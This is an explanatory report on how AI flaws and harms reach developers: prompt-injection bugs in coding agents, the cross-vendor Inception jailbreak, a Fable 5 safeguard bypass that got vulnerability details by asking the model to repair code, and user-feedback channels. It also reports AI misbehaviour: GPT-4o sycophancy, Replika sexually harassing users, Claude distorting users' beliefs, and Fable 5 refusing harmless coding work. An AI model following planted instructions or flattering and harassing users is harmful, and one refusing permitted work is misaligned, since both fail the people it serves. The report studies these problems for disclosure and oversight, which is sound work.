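Security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of findings through August 2025, mostly about coding agents, and vendors responded to them at very different speeds. Microsoft took about six weeks to patch a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) that let planted text make the agent run commands on a programmer's computer. Rehberger had reported similar problems in the coding agent Devin in April. Its maker, Cognition, still had not fixed them about four months later, and he published them anyway.

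EchoLeak and the GitHub Copilot flaw received CVE identifiers, but Aonan Guan's prompt injections did not, even though Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid him for them. Anyone who counts such flaws by searching the CVE catalogue will therefore miss some that vendors accepted.

### One jailbreak, eight products

Vendors respond least consistently to bypasses of content safeguards, partly because they disagree about whether these are vulnerabilities. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a technique called Inception, reported by David Kuszmar, which worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta's assistant and Mistral's. A second technique, reported by Jacob Liddle, worked on all except Meta's. An attacker could use either one, with almost the same wording on each product, to get instructions about drugs,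 weapons, phishing emails or malicious software. The centre considered each jailbreak minor on its own but thought that the number of products affected raised the risk.

The centre notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, 17 to 50 days after notifying them. Six had sent no statement by then, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

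Only DeepSeek had answered, after three weeks. It thanked the reporters but argued that the model had made up the supposedly secret details in the example, so nothing had leaked. It classed the technique as a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability" and promised to keep improving its protections. On that basis the centre recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although the centre's own notice names DeepSeek among the products on which Inception worked. The record has no category for a vendor that, like DeepSeek, denies that a jailbreak makes its product vulnerable without denying that it worked.

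It is also hard to tell which vendors fixed the jailbreak. In its summary, the centre says various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent it, but it reproduces only DeepSeek's statement. Other vendors may have made repairs without sending a statement for publication, in which case outsiders could not identify them.

### A report marked "resolved"

In December 2026, a researcher complained that Inception still worked on Claude and that Anthropic was not answering him, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr. The researcher is evidently Kuszmar. The CERT Coordination Center credits him with Inception, and the Greek article links to an IEEE Spectrum account, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, whose findings the AI news digest AInauten attributes to him.

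According to iGuRu.gr, a researcher found seven kinds of jailbreak and described them in July with collaborators from the CERT centre. Two worked on Claude, and he reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November, he tried the Inception jailbreak again and found Claude vulnerable to exactly the same prompts.

This account comes from Kuszmar, who has a cause to promote because he wants companies to slow deployment. But his main claim is unusually easy to check, because Anthropic only needs to run the old prompts. If he is right, "resolved" may have been true of an older model. Anthropic has replaced its leading model several times since March 2025, and a new model can have a weakness that was fixed in an earlier one. An AI developer could guard against this with little effort by rerunning reported jailbreaks on each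 new version, as software developers rerun tests for old bugs.

Anthropic might also consider Inception too minor for much attention. Its paid biology programme excludes narrow jailbreaks, and the techniques in the complaint produced, among other things, recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, which the programme doesn't cover. It would be reasonable to rank the report low on those grounds, but not to leave the finder guessing. If Anthropic had told him that it accepted the remaining risk, he could have disputed the decision openly.

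Anthropic has been clearer that it does not want reports of extracted system prompts. Soon after Fable 5's launch, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken the model, which Anthropic disputed, and published what he said was its system prompt. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the text was genuine. In July, Anthropic explained that it doesn't try to stop people from extracting system prompts because they pose no cybersecurity risk and it publishes them itself.

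### The report that took Fable 5 offline

A safeguard bypass also led to the most drastic response to any AI flaw report so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, both were offline for every customer because of a report by Amazon researchers.

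Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several more steps by hand to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

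Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, explains why this could matter to an attacker. A model has to find a vulnerability to fix it, so its fixes reveal where the original program is weak. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*, an Italian report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, says the researchers found vulnerabilities in at least four programs. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had also written code to demonstrate an exploit.

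The finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which also relies on the Journal, reports that he personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Kahn mentions a phone call with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it could have raised the matter privately. An Amazon spokesperson would not discuss details but told reporters that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks, so it is unclear whether Amazon or the government made the first contact.

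Kahn writes that it is also unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards and when it first contacted Anthropic. Without the date of first contact, nobody can judge whether Amazon followed coordinated disclosure. Moussouris writes that nobody was expecting export controls when Anthropic asked for her opinion, so Anthropic apparently had the report before the government acted. But if Amazon tested the public release, Anthropic had at most three days to respond. By comparison, the curl maintainers' quick fix for a medium-severity bug took eleven days.

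At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring it to get a licence before transferring either model to another country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg had obtained. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to thezvi, citing the Journal, the government had intended this.

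The order also applied to allies. British prime minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, but the US government refused. Thezvi points out that the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, lost access to the model as a result.

### The government's reasons

On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Most public information about the government's thinking comes from unnamed officials and one former adviser.

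The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* relays two complaints that officials made to the news site Axios. The first was that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the government to set up a clearinghouse to review new models, which an executive order had called for earlier that month, although participation was supposed to be voluntary. The second was that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur. Anthropic had admitted this at launch, but every developer of language models knows that its models could be jailbroken. The Decoder's writer thinks this complaint mainly shows how little the officials understood about AI, though he adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2023 that a jailbreak could be a matter of life or death. Officials who took such warnings seriously may well have found the phrase "narrow jailbreak"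 less reassuring than Anthropic intended.

Punto Informatico reports a different explanation from David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration on AI. He claimed that the government had asked Anthropic to correct the problem and that Anthropic had done nothing. The government then gave it 90 minutes to block access to the models before imposing the ban. The same article cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials also worried a Chinese group might have gained access.

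Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source claimed that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as reviewer had worsened the dispute, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Support for her analysis from Chris Krebs, whom Donald Trump had fired as head of the government's cybersecurity agency during his first term, apparently made matters worse.

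These accounts give different justifications for the order. If a Chinese group had obtained the model, restricting access might have been sensible regardless of what Amazon had found. The complaint about not waiting for the clearinghouse is procedural and doesn't explain the urgency. Sacks's version comes closest to an ordinary disclosure dispute, in which a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, but it conflicts with Anthropic's description of the order as a misunderstanding. The government could resolve some of the disagreement by publishing what it asked Anthropic to do, and when.

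### Whether Amazon had found a jailbreak

Moussouris denies that the technique bypassed anything. She argues that programmers need a model to fix faulty code, explain why the fix matters and test the result, and that Fable 5 was doing this. Her description of Amazon's experiment matches Anthropic's, which is somewhat reassuring because she had read the report and believed she was the only outside expert who had.

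Anthropic later conceded more than she did, describing the technique as a way of bypassing the safeguards, though only at the edge of what they are meant to block. This description is more convincing because Fable 5 refused one request and then answered another that revealed much the same information, so the safeguard did not work as its designers intended. That doesn't show how much the failure would help an attacker.

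More than a hundred security professionals and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, which they argued would help very little. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that defenders were losing their best tools while Chinese models kept improving. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, which supported the claim that its models were not uniquely good at this.

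A good reply to this, which thezvi reports but rejects, is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only flowers, the keeper still has to worry about the cage. Similarly, the easy vulnerabilities in Amazon's test may not show the most Fable 5 would have done. The researchers had chosen known or planted flaws, which can show whether a model will help but not how much more it can help than other tools. The comparison with weaker models has the same limit, because it shows only that these flaws were easy to find.

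The blogger thezvi proposes settling the matter with an experiment on real, unpatched programs in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Testers who did not know where the flaws were would try Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and compare the results with those of the other two models. Anthropic does not mention such an experiment in its account of its own tests. It does report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension. So by Anthropic's account, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

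Moussouris also objected to export controls as a remedy. She had served in the US expert group on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" that were so broad they inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks. Negotiators spent years winning exemptions for defensive work. She feared that the Fable 5 order would hamper defenders in the same way.

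### The new classifier and its cost

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it, with the classifier it had trained to block Amazon's technique.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction looks too strong, at least for the specific technique Amazon reported, which the classifier nearly always blocks. The second was right, because the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic lists debugging and the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign uses that the classifiers are not supposed to block, so it closed a minor bypass partly by obstructing work it wanted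 to allow.

These false alarms added to many others. Anthropic had already set Fable 5 to refuse a wider range of probably harmless requests than any of its earlier models, and Stamos recalled in his letter that security experts had joked about the strictness on launch day. Anthropic's announcement gives a success rate for the new classifier but no false-alarm rate, so customers can't tell how much ordinary work it interrupts. The fallback to Opus 4.8 limits the disruption, but customers who paid for Fable 5 still get a weaker model when it is used.

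After the model's return, Luta Security argued that the controls had not slowed attackers at all, since they could keep using open-weight and foreign models, and that self-limiting models are more dangerous than models with no guardrails. The second claim goes beyond the evidence from this episode. False alarms take up defenders' time, but measuring the net effect would also require estimating how many attacks the classifiers prevented.

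The episode changed how Anthropic handles jailbreak reports. Besides the new HackerOne programme and the draft severity scale, it promised to tell government officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards with them for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. These measures should help when a finder reports to Anthropic first, but they do not bind a finder who goes to the government, as Amazon's chief executive did.

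### What the published cases leave out

Some of these vendors took months to respond, and for others the published accounts don't allow a calculation.

| Case | Class | Outcome | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron's access to OpenAI | Conventional flaw that exposed another user's account | Fixed | Not stated |
| AWS server for MCP | Conventional flaw | Fixed, with a public bulletin | Not stated |
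| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompt injection | Fixed, with a CVE identifier | About five months |
| GitHub Copilot | Prompt injection | Fixed, with a CVE identifier | About six weeks |
| Devin | Prompt injection | Published without a fix | None after about four months |
| Inception on Claude | Safeguard bypass | Marked resolved, but the finder disagrees | Disputed |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Safeguard bypass | New classifier | Under three weeks from the government's order |

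Averaging these times, or using the table to estimate how often vendors fix what people report, would be misleading. Researchers who follow coordinated disclosure usually wait for a fix before publishing, so flaws that are never fixed are less likely to appear. Vendors had fixed all five of the flaws that Alt Security made public, for example, but many of the dozens it was keeping private had no fix.

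Complaints distort the picture in the other direction. Kuszmar had a reason to go public because, by his account, Anthropic had stopped answering. Someone whose jailbreak report got a prompt reply and a lasting fix would have had much less to tell a journalist, and might have signed a nondisclosure agreement. People also rarely write about a rejected report unless they think the company was wrong, so correct rejections, which are probably the majority, are seldom made public.

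Hacktron, Aim Security and Alt Security are security companies, so they also benefit from publicizing dramatic findings about famous companies. Reports of a stolen document or a hijacked account make better publicity than evidence that a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice in one language than in another. Researchers may have found and privately reported many flaws of the second kind.

Even the Fable 5 case, by far the best documented of these, became public only because the government shut the model down. Amazon's researchers had found what Anthropic considered a borderline bypass. Anthropic could have handled it as another confidential report, and the public would then probably never have learned that the bypass existed or that fixing it made the model worse at routine programming.

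## What ordinary users report, and what those reports catch

Most people who get a bad answer from a chatbot aren't looking for weaknesses, and they can't tell whether anyone else has had the same problem. But they can press the thumbs-down button in a second. This sends the developer the conversation along with the complaint, while a bounty researcher has to put that evidence together by hand.

### What happens after someone presses the button

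Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT about a rash and gets advice she thinks is dangerous. OpenAI tells users in her position to tap the thumbs-down, choose "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern", and follow the prompts. She could instead use OpenAI's *Report Content* web form, but it covers policy violations and illegal content, so careless medical advice fits it poorly. The form asks for links to the content and whether she thinks it is illegal. Shared chats, advertisements and custom versions of ChatGPT have their own reporting menus.

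OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that automated systems and a trained team of experts then review the reports. It doesn't explain how they divide the work or what share of reports a person reads.

What happens after a report is even less clear. OpenAI lists warnings, blocked responses and, rarely, account bans, but describes these as responses to content that its automated tools detect. Warnings and bans also act on the user rather than the model. In OpenAI's one example of a report changing ChatGPT's behaviour, its Model Quality team may review a reported website and apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on it. OpenAI doesn't tell the woman with the rash whether she will get a reply, how long a review takes, or whether anyone will correct the advice.

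She may also have given OpenAI more than she intended. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, once a user rates a response, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training, but it keeps conversations that its safety classifiers have flagged as policy violations for up to two years. The rule for rated conversations also applies to business customers, whose data Anthropic doesn't otherwise use for training by default.

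Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. This protects privacy but presumably makes it hard to ask the user follow-up questions. The stored conversation also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. If instructions hidden in a shared document hijacked the assistant, the report might not include that document.

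The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether OpenAI answers people who use its web form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes how researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Ireland and, on 17 September 2025, reported 20 ChatGPT responses about self-harm and eating disorders. In two weeks they received one reply, which came after seven days and didn't identify which report it answered. The test was small, and OpenAI may have treated 20 reports from one account on one day as a single complaint. Staff may also have read reports without answering them, though a real teenager would have had no way of knowing that.

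### A fault in one conversation in 100,000

A developer can rarely learn much from one complaint about an answer and has to wait for similar complaints, which may come slowly if the fault is rare.

If a chatbot handled a billion conversations a day, a fault affecting one in 100,000 of them would spoil 10,000 conversations a day. If one affected user in 1,000 reported it, there would be ten reports a day.

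If people also report one in 1,000 of the other conversations, those ten reports arrive among about a million others. Even if complaints come in at random, the daily total will typically vary by about 1,000, so nobody could detect the fault from the total. Sorting reports into categories makes it easier to detect. In a category that normally receives 100 reports a day, the typical variation is about ten, so ten extra reports on one day mean little. Over nine days, the excess would be 90 and the typical variation only 30, which is a good reason to investigate, but by then the fault would have spoiled 90,000 conversations.

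The content of user reports can matter more than their number. If ten users describe the same odd behaviour, and nobody normally complains about it, a program that groups similar reports could find theirs on the first day. If they say only that the chatbot has got worse, their reports look like thousands of others.

The example also assumes that users notice the fault. If the wrong answers are so plausible that only one affected user in 100,000 complains, the company will receive one report every ten days.

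### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had plenty of user feedback when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, but misread it. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

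Users' own ratings had probably helped to cause the sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed.

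OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

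OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday, four days after the first release, it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't explain which feedback persuaded it. It probably wasn't a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the A/B test had used the same kind of rating and had favoured the update. Written complaints may have been more useful, since a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was good or just pleasing. Users also rate one conversation at a time. Someone might enjoy being called brilliant and only become suspicious days later, after the model had praised everything else as well.

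OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and similar behaviour as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people come to resent, but it will do less for people who never realise that the model misled them.

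### Claude's three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's best-documented failure of 2025 involved the opposite problem, because users were complaining accurately and the company couldn't make sense of the complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to three faults in the systems that run Claude:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that accepted much longer inputs.
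- From 25 August, a misconfiguration sometimes made very unlikely tokens likely. A few users who wrote in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.
- Around the same date, a change in how Claude selects tokens exposed a hidden compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, when the first fault affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic between servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

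The earlier reports were easy to miss, as a hypothetical example shows. If users disliked 1% of normal answers and 5% of misrouted ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall dislike rate from 1% to only 1.03%. Misrouting 16% would raise it to 1.64%, which would be hard to overlook.

The fault also affected users unevenly. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, so one person could repeatedly get poor responses while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Users who disagreed about whether Claude had got worse could all have been describing their own experience accurately.

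Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation because they restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. A complaint on social media could therefore alert the company without giving its engineers anything to examine, whereas a thumbs-down on the answer sent them the conversation.

User reports also led Anthropic to revise its first estimate of the damage. It reversed the token-selection change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 consistent with the same bug, and reversed the change there on 12 September. The public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), records the Opus 3 problem that day. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution.

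Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live product. It also planned tools to help engineers investigate users' complaints without weakening privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users again made valid complaints about Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, attributes the problems to three changes to Claude Code and related products, not to the underlying models.

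The first was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to lower the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long delays were making Claude Code appear frozen. Its internal tests had found only a slight loss of intelligence. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on the default. After more complaints, the company reversed the change on 7 April.

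The second change contained a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after an hour away. Instead, it discarded the reasoning on every turn for the rest of that session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also caused a seemingly unrelated complaint, that some people were using up their allowance unusually fast. The bug had got through code review and several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

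The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction telling Claude to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had found no problem. During the wider investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says that people who used its feedback command, or who posted specific and reproducible examples online, ultimately allowed it to identify and fix the problems. Willison (2026), an outside developer, concluded that the many complaints over the previous two months had been "grounded in real problems". For the first change, though, users mainly persuaded Anthropic that it had made a poor tradeoff, rather than revealing a hidden fault. For the third, their reports prompted the investigation, but a test found the harmful line.

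The company's remedies mostly concern its own testing. It will have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every system prompt change on each model, and release risky changes gradually.

| Fault | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 (rollback began) | 4 |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 (first fix) | 30 |
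| Stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Token-selection bug | About 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September 2025 (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 |
| Lower default reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The developers took between four days and about five weeks to fix these faults, but the table leaves out faults that nobody fixed, as do the published cases from bounty researchers. All seven faults began with a change the developer had made and could undo. If a weakness had been present since a model's first release, users would have no earlier period to compare it with.

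### Complaints typed into the chat

Many people complain to the chatbot itself. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for user feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, message by message, and found that praise was rare. From the fifth turn onwards, 85 of 86 user messages in the WildChat sample and 24 of 25 in the LMSYS sample contained feedback.

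Liu and colleagues counted any sign that the previous answer hadn't fully satisfied the user, including a rephrased question or a request to label the axis of a chart. These figures therefore don't mean that nearly every long conversation goes wrong, and a developer looking for safety problems would have to discard most of what they counted.

Estimates of how common such feedback is also depend heavily on the method. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. *WildFeedback* (2024) found it in about 12.8% of 148,715 such conversations from the same collection, using a different test for satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Both studies used language models for the labelling. When Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini against their own labels, it found only 36% of the messages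 that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Current models would probably do better, but a developer would need to check them the same way before relying on their counts.

Praise can be misleading too. Requests that came before praise were slightly more toxic, on average, than requests chosen at random. Liu and colleagues found people praising the model for answering improper requests, and some users in the LMSYS collection praised it to encourage it during a jailbreak. A company that trained on such praise without checking it could reward its model when its safeguards fail.

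### Reviews of a companion chatbot

App-store reviews are public, so outside researchers can study them without the developer's cooperation. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) used them to study Replika, a chatbot people use for friendship and emotional support. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the US Google Play Store, covering September 2017 to October 2023.

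The researchers removed very short and very long reviews and kept those a program classified as negative, which left 35,105 reviews. GPT-3.5 then flagged 1,040 as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human reviewers rejected 240 of these, leaving 800, or about 2.3% of the negative reviews.

In 177 (22%) of the 800 reviews, users described persistent misbehaviour, such as advances that continued after they objected. In 106, users reported unwanted requests for photos or unwanted photos from the chatbot. Another 85 described failures of safety measures, such as Replika ignoring a relationship setting or an instruction to stop. Some reviewers raised concerns about inappropriate behaviour towards minors.

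The study can't show how common the harassment was, because most users never write a review, the reviews came without transcripts, and nobody checked the negative reviews that GPT-3.5 had not flagged. Excluding reviews longer than 68 tokens kept costs down but may have removed some of the most detailed accounts. Even so, 800 separate complaints are good evidence of a recurring problem.

Reviews also let people object to problems beyond a single response. In 93 cases, users complained about the app's marketing, which they felt used sexual content to entice them. A thumbs-down on a flirtatious message would give the developer little reason to reconsider how it sells the product.

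### What users cannot see

People complain about failures they recognise, such as a refusal or Thai text in an English answer. But a man who asks a chatbot to summarise a 60-page contract because he doesn't want to read it may rate the summary highly even if it leaves out the clause on early termination. The more a user depends on the model's knowledge, the less able he is to report its mistakes. Unequal treatment is also hard to notice, because each person sees only their own answer and can't compare it with what someone from another group would have received.

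Flattery is even harder to catch through user reports, because the user may like it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. In the most serious cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or told people they really were prophets. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the conversations for severity.

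In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. The rate is 76 times that of the invented fault above, so these conversations should be much easier to find from complaints.

Complaints might not reveal it, however. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and in those where the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. It fell well below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't their own. Many of those users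 expressed regret, some of them immediately after sending messages that Claude had written for them.

These ratings are limited evidence because they cover whole conversations, so a user might have been rewarding something unrelated. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The effect on training is also uncertain. Anthropic uses preference models, which predict what people will like, to help train Claude. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, selecting answers with a standard preference model didn't substantially increase this kind of behaviour, which is more reassuring than the raw ratings, but it didn't substantially reduce it either.

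The study suggests a way to find harms that users almost never report, such as those in conversations they enjoyed. Its software samples ordinary conversations, rates them and groups similar cases into summaries, so researchers don't have to read people's chats. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the software is better suited to finding patterns than to judging a particular conversation. It also relies on one version of Claude to recognise flattery by other versions.

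### People with no button to press

Chatbots harm some people who have never used them. In early 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Users who got the images they requested had no reason to complain. The women pictured had good reason to, but they had no conversation to rate and might not have had accounts.

Anyone can report a ChatGPT conversation that a user has published through a link, without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* But someone who finds a fake image of herself in a group chat probably won't have a link to the conversation that produced it. She could ask the site hosting the image to remove it, which might limit the damage, but the model could produce another unless someone also tells the developer.

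A form would be useful to her only if it accepted a copy of the image without requiring a link or an account. Her report would also have to reach both the people who can change the model and those who remove content.

Other affected people never learn that a chatbot was involved. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what someone else thought or felt. Claude called users' partners narcissistic or abusive after hearing one side of the story, and some users ended relationships based on its judgments. A few of those partners may well have been abusive. The others had no chance to correct the account and, unlike the woman in the fake image, had no output to show anyone.

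## Reporting to registers, coordinators and authorities

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots has to tell five developers. Each has its own form and its own definition of a flaw, and none has much reason to warn its competitors. Sometimes the developer is the wrong recipient, for instance when it has stopped answering or when an employee believes it is hiding an accident. Several outside bodies take reports in these cases. Some keep a public record, others contact the vendors, and a few are government offices that can investigate.

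### Registers and coordinators

The AI Incident Database collects accounts of incidents involving any company's AI products, mostly from the news media, and classifies them so that researchers can look for trends. A hospital could use it to learn how chatbots have failed elsewhere. It is less useful to someone who has found a new flaw, because it has no process for passing reports to vendors. Independent researchers developed a similar public collection, AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository).

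The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also accepts flaws that have not yet harmed anyone and sorts its entries under security, ethics and performance. A model's tendency to give worse answers about one group of people fits badly into the CVE catalogue but clearly belongs in AVID.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It has drawn up a common reporting framework so that countries can record incidents in the same way. When Longpre and colleagues examined the framework for their FLARE-AI study, some governments, including the Dutch, were using it to share information internally. The OECD had not yet turned it into a form the public could submit.

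MITRE, which manages the CVE catalogue, also runs ATLAS, a collection of real attacks on AI systems and defences against them. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, takes reports of vulnerabilities in AI products much as it does for those in other software. The table compares these bodies using the study's findings.

| Body | What it accepts | What it does with a report | Fields on the form | Anonymous reports? |
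|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Adds it to a public database | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Adds it to a public repository | 10 | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Adds it to a public catalogue | 13 to 19 | No |
| OECD framework | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Lets governments exchange it in a common format | 29 | No |
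| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents, chiefly attacks | Shares it with other organisations, with no route to publication | 53 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Contacts the vendors, then publishes a notice | 23 to 29 | Yes |

CERT/CC's handling of Inception, the jailbreak that worked on eight products, shows what a coordinator adds. The centre combined David Kuszmar's report with a similar one that the companies might otherwise have treated as unrelated. It then published even though most of the companies had sent no statement, so their silence could not keep the matter private. But it could not make anyone fix the problem or explain what they had done.

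### What a comparison of 12 reporting systems found

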